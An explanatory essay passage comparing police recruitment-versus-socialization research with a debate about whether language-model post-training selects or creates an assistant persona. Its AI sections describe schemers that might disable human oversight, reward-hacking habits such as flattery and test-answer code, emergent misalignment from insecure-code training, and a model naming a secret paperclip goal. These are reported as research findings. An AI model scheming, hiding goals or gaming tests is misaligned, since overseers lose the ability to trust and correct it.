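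Much stronger evidence comes from the United States. *Late adolescents entering college intending a career as police officers* (Reny, Roman and colleagues, 2025) used surveys of 13.2 million new college students from 1967 to 2010, of whom 108,400 expected to work in law enforcement. The students answered during orientation, before classes began. Aspiring officers held more right-leaning views than other students on most of the 33 questions, including those on immigration, gay rights and the death penalty.

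The differences were small. Where they were statistically significant and in the expected direction, they averaged 0.11 standard deviations, which would put the average future officer to the right of about 54 per cent of other students. Including the other questions would lower that average. Future officers did not differ significantly from other students on abolishing affirmative action, and they were less opposed to busing children to integrate schools. Some students who planned to join the police will have ended up in other jobs. The survey is good evidence that a gap exists years before the academy, but it doesn't show how large the gap is among people who actually join.

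### Different people at each stage

The 1982 probationers, the French officers with a year's training and the German students late in their course were not the same people researchers had measured as newcomers. Lin and colleagues followed recruits over time and also measured an older cohort, so their data show how much this can matter. On their prejudice scale, where lower scores mean more prejudice, new recruits scored 4.67 and cadets entering police service scored 4.51. Someone who compared the two groups would conclude that four years of police education had moved people 0.16 points towards prejudice. The new recruits who were followed moved twice as far in two years.

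The older cohort may have been more tolerant to begin with, or recruits may recover in the second half of the course. Some cadets had also failed an exam and left. The data can't separate these explanations, but they show the shortcut was wrong by a factor of two within one institution.

In Germany, a difference between intakes is a more likely source of error than dropout. Dropout may have contributed to the opposite result, since recruits who resigned in the Derbyshire study were more punitive than the rest. But if one student in ten left, those students would have to be two standard deviations more punitive than the others for their departure to lower the average by 0.2 standard deviations.

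Gatto and colleagues' finding about prejudice as a norm makes socialization more plausible in France, because we would expect it if officers learned prejudice from colleagues. But the finding isn't conclusive, because recruits who disliked the norm may have resigned, leaving behind those who accepted it.

Differences between career stages can also reflect who gets promoted. Wirsching (2026), in *The Limits of Merit*, linked New York police officers' entrance exams, promotions, departures and voter registrations, using records on more than 99,000 exam takers. Research and reform have concentrated on the exam, but she argues that selection continues well beyond it. Experienced officers are therefore a filtered group, and researchers need to allow for more filtering when they compare longer careers.

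### What holds up

The best evidence that the job itself changes people comes from exam and voting records. In *Police Work and Political Identity*, Goncalves and Tuttle (2024) compared people in Florida who passed a police exam with people who failed one in the same year, before and after the exam. Passing raised Republican registration by 1.6 percentage points and the chance of ever working as a police officer by 30 points. Dividing the first effect by the second, as in a lottery study, gives an effect of police work on Republican registration of 5.4 points.

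Florida officers were 13.7 percentage points more likely to be registered Republicans than other voters, so the job explains about 40 per cent of the gap and selection the remaining 60. This split assumes that the job has the same effect on every other officer as on people who joined because they passed. The 60 per cent includes differences in age, sex and race between officers and voters, as well as any preference for the job.

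People who pass exams differ from people who fail them, and they might have been drifting to the right anyway. Goncalves and Tuttle have two good replies. First, the same comparison among firefighter applicants, who also lean Republican, showed only a small and statistically insignificant effect. Second, in Columbus, Ohio, they compared applicants who barely passed with those who barely failed, and found an effect only in years when barely passing made a real difference to the chance of being hired. If disappointment at failing had pushed people away from the party of "law and order", the effect should have appeared in the other years too.

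The effect was larger for officers who joined departments with more Republican colleagues, which suggests that officers influence each other, as in the Dallas research on field training officers. Florida tests people before the academy and again after it. Where the comparison uses the second exam, both groups have had the training, so any difference between them must have come from the job, or from failing to get it, rather than from the academy.

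The finding that English trainees' values stayed much the same doesn't conflict with the Florida result, because party registration is not a value. The Florida result does rule out, at least for politics, the strong version of the predispositional model, in which officers' outlook is fixed before they join. It is also much better evidence than the study of recalled officers that seemed to support that model.

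The evidence on entry is also fairly secure. Studies in the United States and Germany, using very different data, have found that people heading for the police lean to the right. But the gap is modest, and the German evidence on trust suggests that some of the ways recruits differ from other people reflect well on them.

The claim that police work erodes early idealism is less secure but still likely. Altruism, trust, confidence in reducing crime and strictness about misconduct each fell in at least one study, and none of the later stages in Lin and colleagues' summary showed an improvement. Part of the decline could come from recruits answering more frankly or maturing. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that academies make recruits more tolerant or less tolerant, because good studies found changes in both directions and the academies were so different. The rise in prejudice in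 Taiwan is probably real, but it was found at only one university.

Nobody has shown that police work substantially changes broad values such as conformity or power. The nearest evidence is in *People and the Place*, by Zubielevitch, Cheung and colleagues, which covers many occupations. It reports that social dominance orientation and work in occupations that reinforce social hierarchies are linked in both directions over time and may influence each other.

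Researchers could give a values questionnaire to everyone who sits a police exam and repeat it three years later, including with those who never joined. The study would have to be large. If passing raises the chance of becoming an officer by 30 percentage points, and police work shifts conformity by 0.2 standard deviations, those who pass would differ from those who fail by only 0.06 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 4,400 people in each group, or about half as many if the first questionnaire predicted the second well. The questionnaire studies in the table followed between 41 and 655 recruits.

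## Two accounts of what reinforcement learning does to a persona

Some AI researchers are having much the same argument about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A finished chatbot is usually polite, eager to help and reluctant to assist with crimes, and the researchers disagree about where that character comes from.

Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of books, web pages, code and forum arguments. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and it writes by drawing one token after another. A model with only this training is called a base model. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into an assistant. Some of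 it is fine-tuning on example conversations that show good answers. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

A persona is a character, with traits and aims, that a model can write as. Predicting the next line of a novel or a forum quarrel requires some grasp of what the people in it want, so pretraining leaves a model able to write as a rude teenager, a patient nurse or a scheming executive. A base model is therefore more like a pool of applicants than a single recruit. Post-training could work by selecting a character from this pool or by creating one that was not in it.

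### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the selection account. All three authors work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and they credit the idea to earlier writers. They start from the fact that a base model can already serve as a crude assistant. If a developer gives it the transcript of a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", it will write the Assistant's next reply. The transcript makes some continuations more probable than others without changing the model's parameters. Marks and colleagues think post-training does not change this basic picture.

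The formal statement of *the persona selection model* has four parts. Pretraining gives the model a range of possible Assistants, some helpful, some rude, some manipulative, each with a probability. Each training example then counts as evidence about which Assistant is speaking, so those that would have given that answer gain probability and the others lose it. Training still leaves a range, so chance and the conversation so far can bring out a somewhat different Assistant each time. Finally, the best way to predict the chatbot's behavior is to ask what the Assistant would do.

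Marks and colleagues hold that post-training refines a persona as well as selecting it. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter summary, says this refinement happens roughly within the space of existing personas and doesn't change the Assistant's basic nature. The model can still learn new skills. For example, post-training must teach it Anthropic's format for asking another program to run a search, because no character in the pretraining text knew that format. Marks and colleagues treat this as the model learning that the Assistant knows the format, much as a police recruit can learn to fill in an arrest form without becoming a different person.

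Refinement changes a member, so the selection account already includes some socialization. It is unclear how much it can include before "selection" becomes the wrong word, and a theory that allowed any amount of refinement would be very hard to refute.

Marks and colleagues also describe a stricter view, which they call "fine-tuning = conditioning". On this view, a fine-tuned model still only predicts text, and training has only updated the probabilities it assigns to possible writers, according to Bayes' theorem. They think this is too strong, partly because post-trained models have some internal features that their base models lack.

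The stricter view has the advantage that we can calculate what it predicts. Marks and colleagues point to experiments in which fine-tuning a model to write computer code with security flaws led it to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Their explanation is that someone who writes such code is more likely to be malicious. Suppose a base model can write as many different programmers, one in 1,000 of whom is malicious and puts a flaw in every program, while the others accidentally leave a flaw in a tenth of theirs. One flawed program raises the probability that the programmer is malicious from 0.1 to 1 per cent, and four in a row raise it to 91 per cent.

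But suppose that one programmer in 100 is so bad that every program has a flaw. Then no number of flawed programs can raise the probability of malice above about 9 per cent, since incompetent and malicious programmers produce the same evidence. Critics have objected on these grounds that the selection account could have explained the opposite result just as easily. A researcher who helped develop the model replied that the flaws in the experiments appeared for no apparent reason and looked deliberate. That may be right, but the account predicts very little until someone estimates how common each kind of character was in the base model.

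### Reward with a penalty for leaving the base model

Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of examples, but a standard result in its theory leads to nearly the same arithmetic. Suppose that the training aims for the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the trained model puts more of its probability on things that were improbable for the base model. A number β (beta) sets how heavily the penalty counts. The best possible policy, meaning the best set of probabilities for the trained model, is then

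trained probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so after multiplying we rescale the results to add up to 1.

In a simple example, a base model has two personas, and β is 0.1. One persona is rare and earns a reward of 1, and the other is common and earns nothing.

| Persona | Base probability | Reward | exp(reward / β) | Product | Trained probability |
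|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01 | 1 | 22,026 | 220.3 | 0.996 |
| Common | 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.004 |

The rare persona goes from one reply in 100 to nearly all of them, and the gain in reward outweighs the penalty. Leaving the model alone would give an average reward of 0.01 and no penalty, for a score of 0.01. Switching entirely to the rare persona would give a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.1 × ln(100), or 0.46, for a score of about 0.54. The policy in the table scores very slightly higher than the complete switch, because keeping a little of the common persona reduces the penalty by more than it reduces the reward.

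Under this formula, a persona with a base probability of 0 stays at 0 whatever its reward, because the reward term only multiplies that probability. Reinforcement learning is then like an admissions office that can make an unlikely applicant almost certain to get in but can't admit anyone who didn't apply. The reward term, exp(reward / β), plays the same role as the likelihood in Bayes' theorem, and a reward of 1 here multiplies the odds on the rare persona by about 22,000.

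The table treats each persona as a single option, but rewards go to particular replies, and the formula also applies to the replies within a persona. If a character checks her arithmetic in 10 per cent of her replies, and those replies earn 0.3 more than the others, then with β at 0.1 the trained model checks in 69 per cent of replies. Every one of those replies was already possible, yet if a colleague went from checking one time in ten to two times in three, we would say that she had changed.

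### Why real training need not follow the formula

The formula describes the best policy, but a training run may never reach it. Reinforcement learning can reward only the replies the model writes, so a very rare persona may never appear and never be reinforced, however large its reward would have been. Developers also stop training long before the probabilities settle.

The formula also assumes that training can adjust the probability of each reply separately. In a real network, all replies depend on the same parameters, so making one answer more likely changes the answers to other questions, including questions that never came up in training. A persona that earned no reward can therefore gain probability as a side effect. The formula does not predict what will happen with those other questions, where a change in character would matter most.

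Some training methods drop the penalty, and others only limit how far each step moves from the model's most recent version. The base model then matters less with every step. Three full rounds at β = 0.1, each starting from the result of the last, have the same effect as one round at β = 0.033.

### The case that training creates something new

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any personas to draw on. Marks and colleagues cite the networks that reached superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go after starting from random parameters, with no human games to learn from. Reinforcement learning must therefore have built whatever in those networks pursues a win. Something similar might happen inside a language model, giving it aims that belong to no persona.

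Marks and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this happens much at present. First, post-training may teach a model little that is new. Second, reusing a persona is an easy way to get the reward. A base model has already learned to write as people who pursue goals in many situations, and nearly all post-training consists of conversations in which a helpful person could plausibly have given the rewarded answer. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers instead of growing a new limb each time.

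Both reasons depend on what post-training is like now. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger post-training will leave more room for agency outside any persona, and that no human-like character might fit a model that learns to run hundreds of factories or read industrial sensors. They add that their account did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew a lot. Their impression carries some weight because they work with the models every day, but they offer no measurement to support it.

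Views differ on how much agency the underlying model has apart from its personas. At one end is the operating system view, in which the model is a neutral engine that runs the Assistant as a computer runs a program, and all the aims are the Assistant's. At the other end is the shoggoth view, named after a fictional alien monster, in which the model has its own inscrutable aims and wears the Assistant as a mask.

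The router view lies in between. Post-training adds a simple mechanism that determines which persona responds. Marks and colleagues imagine a base model with two personas, Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to answer well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. Training might produce an Alice who lies, or it might produce a switch that brings in Bob, who honestly doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. A police force could similarly deceive the public without any officer lying or changing, by sending its worst-informed officer to every press conference.

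In this example, training has selected both personas and created the switch. Each reply reads like something a person would write. Marks and colleagues expect such a crude switch to work poorly in situations unlike its training, but someone who examined only Alice's and Bob's characters would find nothing wrong with either.

### Selection by behaviour

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, use "selection" in another sense in their behavioral selection model. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post one of them wrote in a personal capacity, restates the model. It concerns "cognitive patterns", meaning whatever inside an AI drives its behaviour, and holds that the patterns most likely to survive training are those whose behaviour gets them reinforced. The argument does not require a pattern to have existed in the base model. This kind of selection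 is closer to natural selection, which acts on new variants as readily as on old ones, than to choosing among existing applicants.

The post describes three kinds of pattern that would do well. Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence after training, for its own sake. Schemers want influence as a means to some other long-term goal. Kludges are bundles of narrower habits that happened to be rewarded, such as flattering the user or writing code that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem.

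In the ideal case, all three behave identically during training because each finds the one best way to score well. Their behavior differs only afterwards, when a schemer might try to disable human oversight and a kludge would probably keep flattering people. Police supervisors have a similar difficulty. A probationer may follow every rule because she values rules, because she wants to pass probation, or because she wants to rise to a rank where nobody checks on her, and her conduct record will look the same in each case.

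If the persona selection model were right, the pattern should resemble some character from the pretraining text, which would help to choose between the three kinds. Unlike the persona account, the behavioral selection model explains why reward might favour a pattern no matter whom it resembles. Its author concedes that it leaves out the effect of an AI's own reflection and deliberation, which might turn out to be the main cause of the AI's motives, and expects those motives to keep evolving after training ends.

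### The objection from scale

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, raised the question of scale in response to the persona selection model. In the scenario, the computing power used to train models to act as agents grows until it exceeds what is used for pretraining. Early post-training gives the model a helpful, harmless and honest identity, but later training distorts it. The model's idea of honesty comes to allow convenient phrasing, and it starts to put helpfulness first when the two conflict. It also begins to pursue aims such as gathering resources for their own sake, rather than as means to other goals.

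One of the model's authors replied that this could mean either that personas explain less and less of the AI's behaviour or that the AI plays a worse and worse Assistant. The author asked whether the goals were the Assistant's or the underlying model's. Kokotajlo answered that they were the Assistant's throughout, but that the distinction breaks down as reinforcement learning takes the model further from being a text predictor. The author then suggested that something descended from the Assistant would remain but resemble no persona in the pretraining text, as a bat's wing descends from a limb that looked nothing like it. Kokotajlo confirmed that he meant this.

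The two sides are closer than their labels suggest. Kokotajlo doesn't think that reinforcement learning replaces the persona with an alien, and the other side doesn't rule out that the persona could drift a long way. His account is the closest in this debate to socialization, in which the same recruit goes through the academy and comes out changed beyond recognition. They disagree about how far the persona changes as training increases, an empirical question that nobody has settled.

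### Does training elicit abilities or teach them?

Some of the evidence concerns abilities. If post-training mostly selects, it should bring out abilities the model learned in pretraining, not teach new ones. Marks and colleagues say that researchers understand very poorly whether it does, and they cite one study on each side.

*All Code, No Thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2026) supports the elicitation account. It found that models' ability to reason in a cipher depends on how common the cipher is in pretraining data, and that further fine-tuning improves this ability only slowly. As evidence against the account, Marks and colleagues cite 2025 work by Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues, in which small pretrained models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

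But Donoway's work also contains strong evidence for elicitation. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands can recover 95 per cent. So few parameters leave little room to store a new skill. The two studies are compatible if fine-tuning mostly brings out what the model learned in pretraining, and can also teach something new, but much less efficiently.

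A test before fine-tuning can't tell the two apart, because a model with a hidden ability and a model without it may both score no better than chance. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much information the model absorbs during fine-tuning. They measure the model's surprise at each correct answer in bits, with one bit for a 50:50 guess and zero if the model was certain of the answer. The excess description length is the model's total surprise as it first sees each training example, minus its expected total surprise on the same number of new examples after training.

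Suppose that two models learn to answer yes-or-no questions from 1,000 examples. Both start by guessing, with a surprise of 1 bit per answer, and end by giving the right answer a probability of 93 per cent, with a surprise of 0.1 bits. The first model reaches that level after two examples. Its total surprise is 2 × 1 + 998 × 0.1, or 101.8 bits, which is 1.8 bits more than if it had started at its final level. The second model's surprise falls steadily over all 1,000 examples and averages 0.55 bits, so its excess is 550 − 100, or 450 bits. The two models have identical scores before and after training, but the first needed only a small adjustment, while the second had to learn the subject.

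*Bits That Count*, a 2026 study, applies this measure to tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension. It finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, sometimes as little as one example. But the measure depends on the training method. If each example changes the parameters only slightly, a hidden ability will emerge slowly and look as though the training had taught it.

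Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters far less than supervised fine-tuning does, and that keeping only the strongest direction of change in each block of parameters preserves about 99 per cent of the gain in reasoning. This fits elicitation only indirectly, because one direction in a 4,000-by-4,000 block still takes about 8,000 numbers to describe, which could hold a good deal of information by the standard of *Quantifying Elicitation*.

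None of these studies measured character. A model could learn chess from scratch while the Assistant stayed the same, or become crueller without gaining any ability. Evidence that post-training mostly elicits skills makes it a little more plausible that it mostly selects personas, since both would follow if nearly everything in the model came from pretraining. Evidence that post-training can teach new skills doesn't count much against the persona selection model, which already allows for such learning.

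### What counts as latent

The dispute also depends on what it means for a persona to be latent, that is, for the base model to be able to produce it already. A language model gives every possible token a probability above zero, so a base model could in principle write any text, and no persona starts at exactly 0 in the formula. If "latent" means only "possible", then every persona is latent, and the selection account is true of every training run and therefore uninformative.

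A useful definition needs a threshold, and the choice of threshold can decide the argument. The table below compares three personas that differ only in how often the base model writes as them. Each persona gets a reward of 1, and everything else gets 0.

| Share of the base model's replies | Chance of appearing in 10,000 replies | Share after training, β = 0.1 | Share after training, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
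| 1 in 100 | Almost certain | 0.996 | Over 0.999 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.18 | Over 0.999 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | 0.00002 | 0.33 |

A researcher who read 10,000 replies from the base model would probably conclude that the persona in the middle row wasn't there. Another, who trained the same model with β at 0.05 and saw the persona take over, might conclude that it had been there all along.

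The bottom row shows why the scale of reinforcement learning matters so much to Kokotajlo's objection. If each round of training starts from the result of the last, three rounds at β = 0.1 would take even the one-in-a-billion persona above 0.999. That assumes the persona appears often enough to earn its reward, which it wouldn't at first. Training could still get there gradually, by rewarding replies that lean slightly toward the persona until the model writes others that lean further. Breeders similarly turned wolves into dachshunds by choosing among each generation's puppies, and it would be odd to say that the dachshund was latent in the wolf.

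Researchers also have to measure the probability of a whole character, not of a particular text. Even an ordinary 100-token reply has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ if each token had an even chance, which is far below anything in the table. Researchers therefore have to add up the probabilities of all the replies that would count as in character, which requires a rule for recognising the character. They also have to hold the prompt fixed. If a base model writes as a ruthless spy after ten pages about one, that is weaker evidence that the character was already probable than if it does so after the words "Dear Sir".

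The most workable definition is probably the rate at which the base model writes as the persona, given specified prompts and a specified rule for judging the replies. Researchers could then say that post-training raised a persona's rate from one reply in 100 or from one in a billion, and argue about that rate instead of what the word means.

Developers can also move the threshold. Marks and colleagues want an Assistant with traits that are rare in fiction, such as being comfortable with being switched off or with having no lasting memory. They suggest writing stories about AI systems like that and adding them to the training text before post-training. If this works, a persona that the old base model would hardly ever have produced will be common in the new one, and post-training will only have to select a persona that the developers created with those stories.

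## Testing whether a model's persona was there before training

Researchers can run experiments on language models that they can't run on police recruits. They can save a copy of a model at any point in its training, called a checkpoint, and question it months later. They can train identical copies differently, and they can change the text a model is trained on before it becomes an assistant. Most designs for studying professions therefore have a counterpart for models, often a better-controlled one. Measurement is the weak point, because a base model only continues text and can't answer a questionnaire the way an assistant can.

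### A baseline from inside the model

One way around this is to look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A persona vector is a direction in these activations along which the expression of one trait rises or falls. To find one, researchers write a prompt that brings out a trait such as cruelty and another that suppresses it, and have the model write many replies under each. A second model scores the replies, and the researchers keep only the coherent ones that clearly show or lack the trait. The persona vector is the average activation for the cruel replies minus the average for the others. Adding this vector to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering, should make the text crueller.

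In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for vectors for evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humour at 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions. They first found working vectors after about 0.22 per cent of pretraining, but the vectors may have existed earlier, since the method needs a model that can write coherent replies. The evil vector was near full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector still barely worked at the end of pretraining.

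In a more telling test, Moskvoretskii and colleagues used vectors from early checkpoints to steer the finished, post-trained model, and the vectors still worked. If post-training had built its own representation of cruelty, an early vector for it should have had little effect. The result mostly held in a second model, Apertus-8B, whose earliest available checkpoint came 1.4 per cent of the way through pretraining. The exception was evil, for which vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens hardly affected the post-trained model.

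This is good evidence that post-training reuses what pretraining built, as the selection account predicts. It doesn't establish the stronger claim by Moskvoretskii and colleagues that "Pretraining sets the persona; post-training only tunes its volume," because a trait is only one part of a character. A vector that makes a model more deceptive doesn't show what the deception is for, just as the probationer's rule-following doesn't reveal the motive. The researchers accept that they studied traits, and leave open whether the pattern holds for whole characters.

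Different ways of measuring even a single trait can give different results. Moskvoretskii and colleagues brought out evil in the finished base model in three ways: by describing a cruel man called Alex, by giving examples of dialogue, and by giving example stories. Each method produced a vector that could steer the model, but the cosine similarity between any two of the vectors was below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Two of the empathy questionnaires for medical students disagreed in much the same way.

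The method also affected how readily the persona appeared. With the description, 72 per cent of the pairs of replies were good enough to use, compared with 28 per cent for stories and 14 per cent for dialogue. On neutral prompts without steering, the model's text scored between 1 and 2 out of 100 for evil. If a latent persona is defined by how often a base model writes in that persona, the rate will therefore vary greatly with the prompt.

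Comparisons of the base model with the trained ones are also hard to interpret because the models were prompted differently. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had the base model continue sentences about Alex, such as one in which he finds a neighbour's wallet, but asked the post-trained models ordinary questions in a chat format. Bardi and colleagues had a similar problem because their trainees and the public answered different questionnaires. Steering towards evil, sycophancy and humour seemed to work better after the first stage of post-training than before. Moskvoretskii and colleagues think this is probably because traits are easier to draw out of a model that follows instructions. This effect resembles response shift. Their test of early vectors on the finished model avoids the problem because it uses the same model and questions throughout and varies only the source of the vector.

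Traces of the Assistant itself also appear in base models. Christina Lu and others recorded the activations of three open models as they played 275 characters, from editor to ghost. According to a summary by Anthropic, the direction that best separated the characters, which the researchers call the Assistant Axis, ran from roles like consultant and analyst to roles like hermit and leviathan, with the Assistant near the consultants. The researchers found a very similar axis in the base versions of some of the models, with therapists, consultants and coaches already towards the Assistant's end.

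The axis was already present in the base model, so post-training works with an existing dimension. This is weaker evidence for selection than it sounds, because post-training could still have moved the model along the axis. Civilians vary measurably in conformity before they join the police, but the academy might still change how conformist recruits are. The finding also doesn't show how often the base model wrote as a character at the Assistant's end of the axis, or whether any of those characters had the Assistant's particular mix of traits.

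The third piece of evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on insecure code becomes malicious in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Miles Wang and others examined versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that had become misaligned in this way. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of separate features, and found one they called the "toxic persona" feature. It was more active in the misaligned versions, and turning it up increased the bad behaviour while turning it down reduced it. The feature was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining documents.

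That fits the idea that the training brought forward a kind of villain the model had already learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues add a caution that applies to all three studies. Features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that post-training created. If so, researchers will keep finding reuse partly because reused features are easier to recognize.

### Following a model through post-training

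Measuring a model before and during training shows what it started with and what changed. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models through post-training with 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration. At each checkpoint a model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The researchers call the averages values, but in people they would be called attitudes.

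Supervised fine-tuning on example answers came first and changed the models' answers quickly. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, reaching about that level within the first 9 per cent of the training steps. In the stricter terms of the elicitation studies, such a quick change suggests that the model had little to learn.

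The next stage was preference training, in which a model sees pairs of replies and learns to favour the better one. Bhatia and colleagues report minimal change with two standard sets of pairs, but some of their figures are larger than that suggests. On climate change, one method raised support by 27 points and another by 20. The first method also raised support for immigration by 18 points. For comparison, fine-tuning the small Llama model on the other dataset, Alpaca, raised its support for immigration by 15 points.

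Standard preference data is a weak test of whether preference training can change a model's stances. Bhatia and colleagues found that the better and worse replies in a pair usually took much the same position and differed in style, so the training seldom rewarded a change of position. They therefore built a set of 9,453 prompts, each with one reply for a position and one against it. They trained one copy of a model to favour the supporting replies and another to favour the opposing ones.

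| Change in the rewarded stance, in percentage points | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, trained to support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion, trained to oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Immigration, trained to support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration, trained to oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Climate action, trained to support | +5 | +44 | +24 |
| Climate action, trained to oppose | +4 | +57 | +2 |

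(The figures are for the small Llama model after fine-tuning on WildChat. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning, while DPO and SimPO learn from the pairs directly.)

On abortion, DPO cut the share of neutral answers by about 86 points. The model must therefore have started out neutral at least 86 per cent of the time, with support and opposition together making up at most 14 per cent of its answers. Yet either one could become the dominant view, depending only on which replies the researchers labelled as better. The reweighting formula from the previous section predicts this for an option that is uncommon but available. The result also shows that post-training can overturn a stance set by earlier post-training, which no one would have expected from the results with standard data.

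The comparison between methods is less reliable. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effects to the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, and the model moved further when they loosened it. But they used the settings earlier work recommends for each method, which include a learning rate for DPO 20 times as high as for the other two. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model, so some of DPO's advantage may come from its bigger steps.

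PPO also had a much larger effect on models first trained on Alpaca. In these models, training on opposing replies raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 54 points. However, the published changes for the two Alpaca models, one Llama and one Qwen, are identical to two decimal places on every topic, almost certainly because of a copying error. The 54-point figure is probably correct for one of them, but it is hard to tell which.

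Bhatia and colleagues did not examine pretraining. They can say how far a base model's stances moved once post-training began, but not how the model acquired its first stances or how common each stance would have been under other prompts.

### Giving identical copies different training

Bhatia and colleagues also made a comparison that is impossible with people by training copies of the same base model on WildChat and on Alpaca. On immigration, the WildChat copy of the small Llama model became far more neutral, while the Alpaca copy's neutral answers rose by only one point and its support grew. Since the copies were identical beforehand, the difference must have come from their training. The comparison doesn't require matching on age or schooling or assuming parallel trends, and an untouched copy of the base model does not change while the others train.

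The training data account for most of the difference. About 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral, while 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones were supportive. The researchers examined 500 of the neutral WildChat conversations and found that in 62 per cent the chatbot had refused to take a side, as it was prone to do. A model trained on WildChat had in effect picked up the habits of an older chatbot, as a new member of a profession might pick up those of a senior colleague.

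By the standard used for people, this is socialization, because the training changed the model. A supporter of the selection account would reply that it did so by selecting a more cautious character from those the model could already write as. Comparing copies of the model can't settle that disagreement, because it rules out differences between recruits, which aren't in dispute for models. It can still show whether two copies trained on the same lesson generalized from it differently.

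Marks and colleagues describe experiments from 2025 in which researchers trained models on insecure code, as in the work on emergent misalignment, but rewrote the users' requests to ask for it explicitly. These models did not become broadly malicious. The code was essentially the same with or without the explicit request, so the difference is hard to explain if training simply spreads whatever it rewards. On the selection account, writing bad code when someone asks for it is not evidence of bad character. The researchers call the technique inoculation prompting and compare it with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

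A rival explanation is that a model trained to write insecure code when asked has learned a narrow habit with a clear trigger, and such a habit may spread less than one without a trigger, whether or not the model contains any characters. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding a trigger unrelated to anyone's motives, such as a particular date at the top of each request. If the date alone kept the malice from spreading to requests without the date, the explanation based on character would look much weaker.

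Copies still differ by chance, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. With only one copy per dataset, as with one recruit per academy, researchers can't tell whether a difference comes from the training data or from chance. They can train several copies on each dataset and check whether copies trained on different datasets differ more than copies trained on the same one.

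### Changing what the model reads first

The privates Merton and Rossi studied copied the officers they hoped to join. A base model has no such hopes, but its pretraining text includes a lot about the job it will later do. Marks and colleagues think that information about earlier chatbots influences the characters of current ones, and report that features related to chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa are often active when a model answers as an assistant. A researcher who took the baseline at the end of pretraining would count this influence as something the model already had, just as a researcher who surveys recruits on their first day counts anticipatory socialization as selection.

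A model can learn how a persona behaves from descriptions alone. In a 2023 experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. They never showed it examples of Pangolin doing this, but when they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it wrote in German.

The descriptions can also be wrong, as they were for the new soldiers who overestimated how eager veterans were to fight. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI taking over the world. They find it very implausible that anything in the model's post-training encouraged that goal. Because the opening words required a secret goal, the answer is evidence of which story the model knew,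 but little evidence of what it would do.

One test is to change the stories about AI in the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues report that in 2026 Cameron Tice and others added more descriptions of AI systems behaving badly, or behaving well, to that text. After post-training, the assistants behaved correspondingly worse or better.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested when in training such text matters. They wrote a constitution, a list of principles for an assistant, and had a model add short first-person comments based on it to about a tenth of their pretraining documents. Each comment followed the same marker that would later introduce the assistant's replies. One version of their model was trained on these comments throughout pretraining, one only in the final stage, and one never. All versions then had the same supervised fine-tuning.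 The first two learned from the same comments and documents, so only the timing differed.

On dilemmas the training had not targeted, the early version chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late version. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, while the late and untreated versions favoured learning and creativity. But the late version was at least as good as the early one at resisting users who try to trick a model into harmful answers. Late training may teach an assistant what to refuse more easily than what to prioritise.

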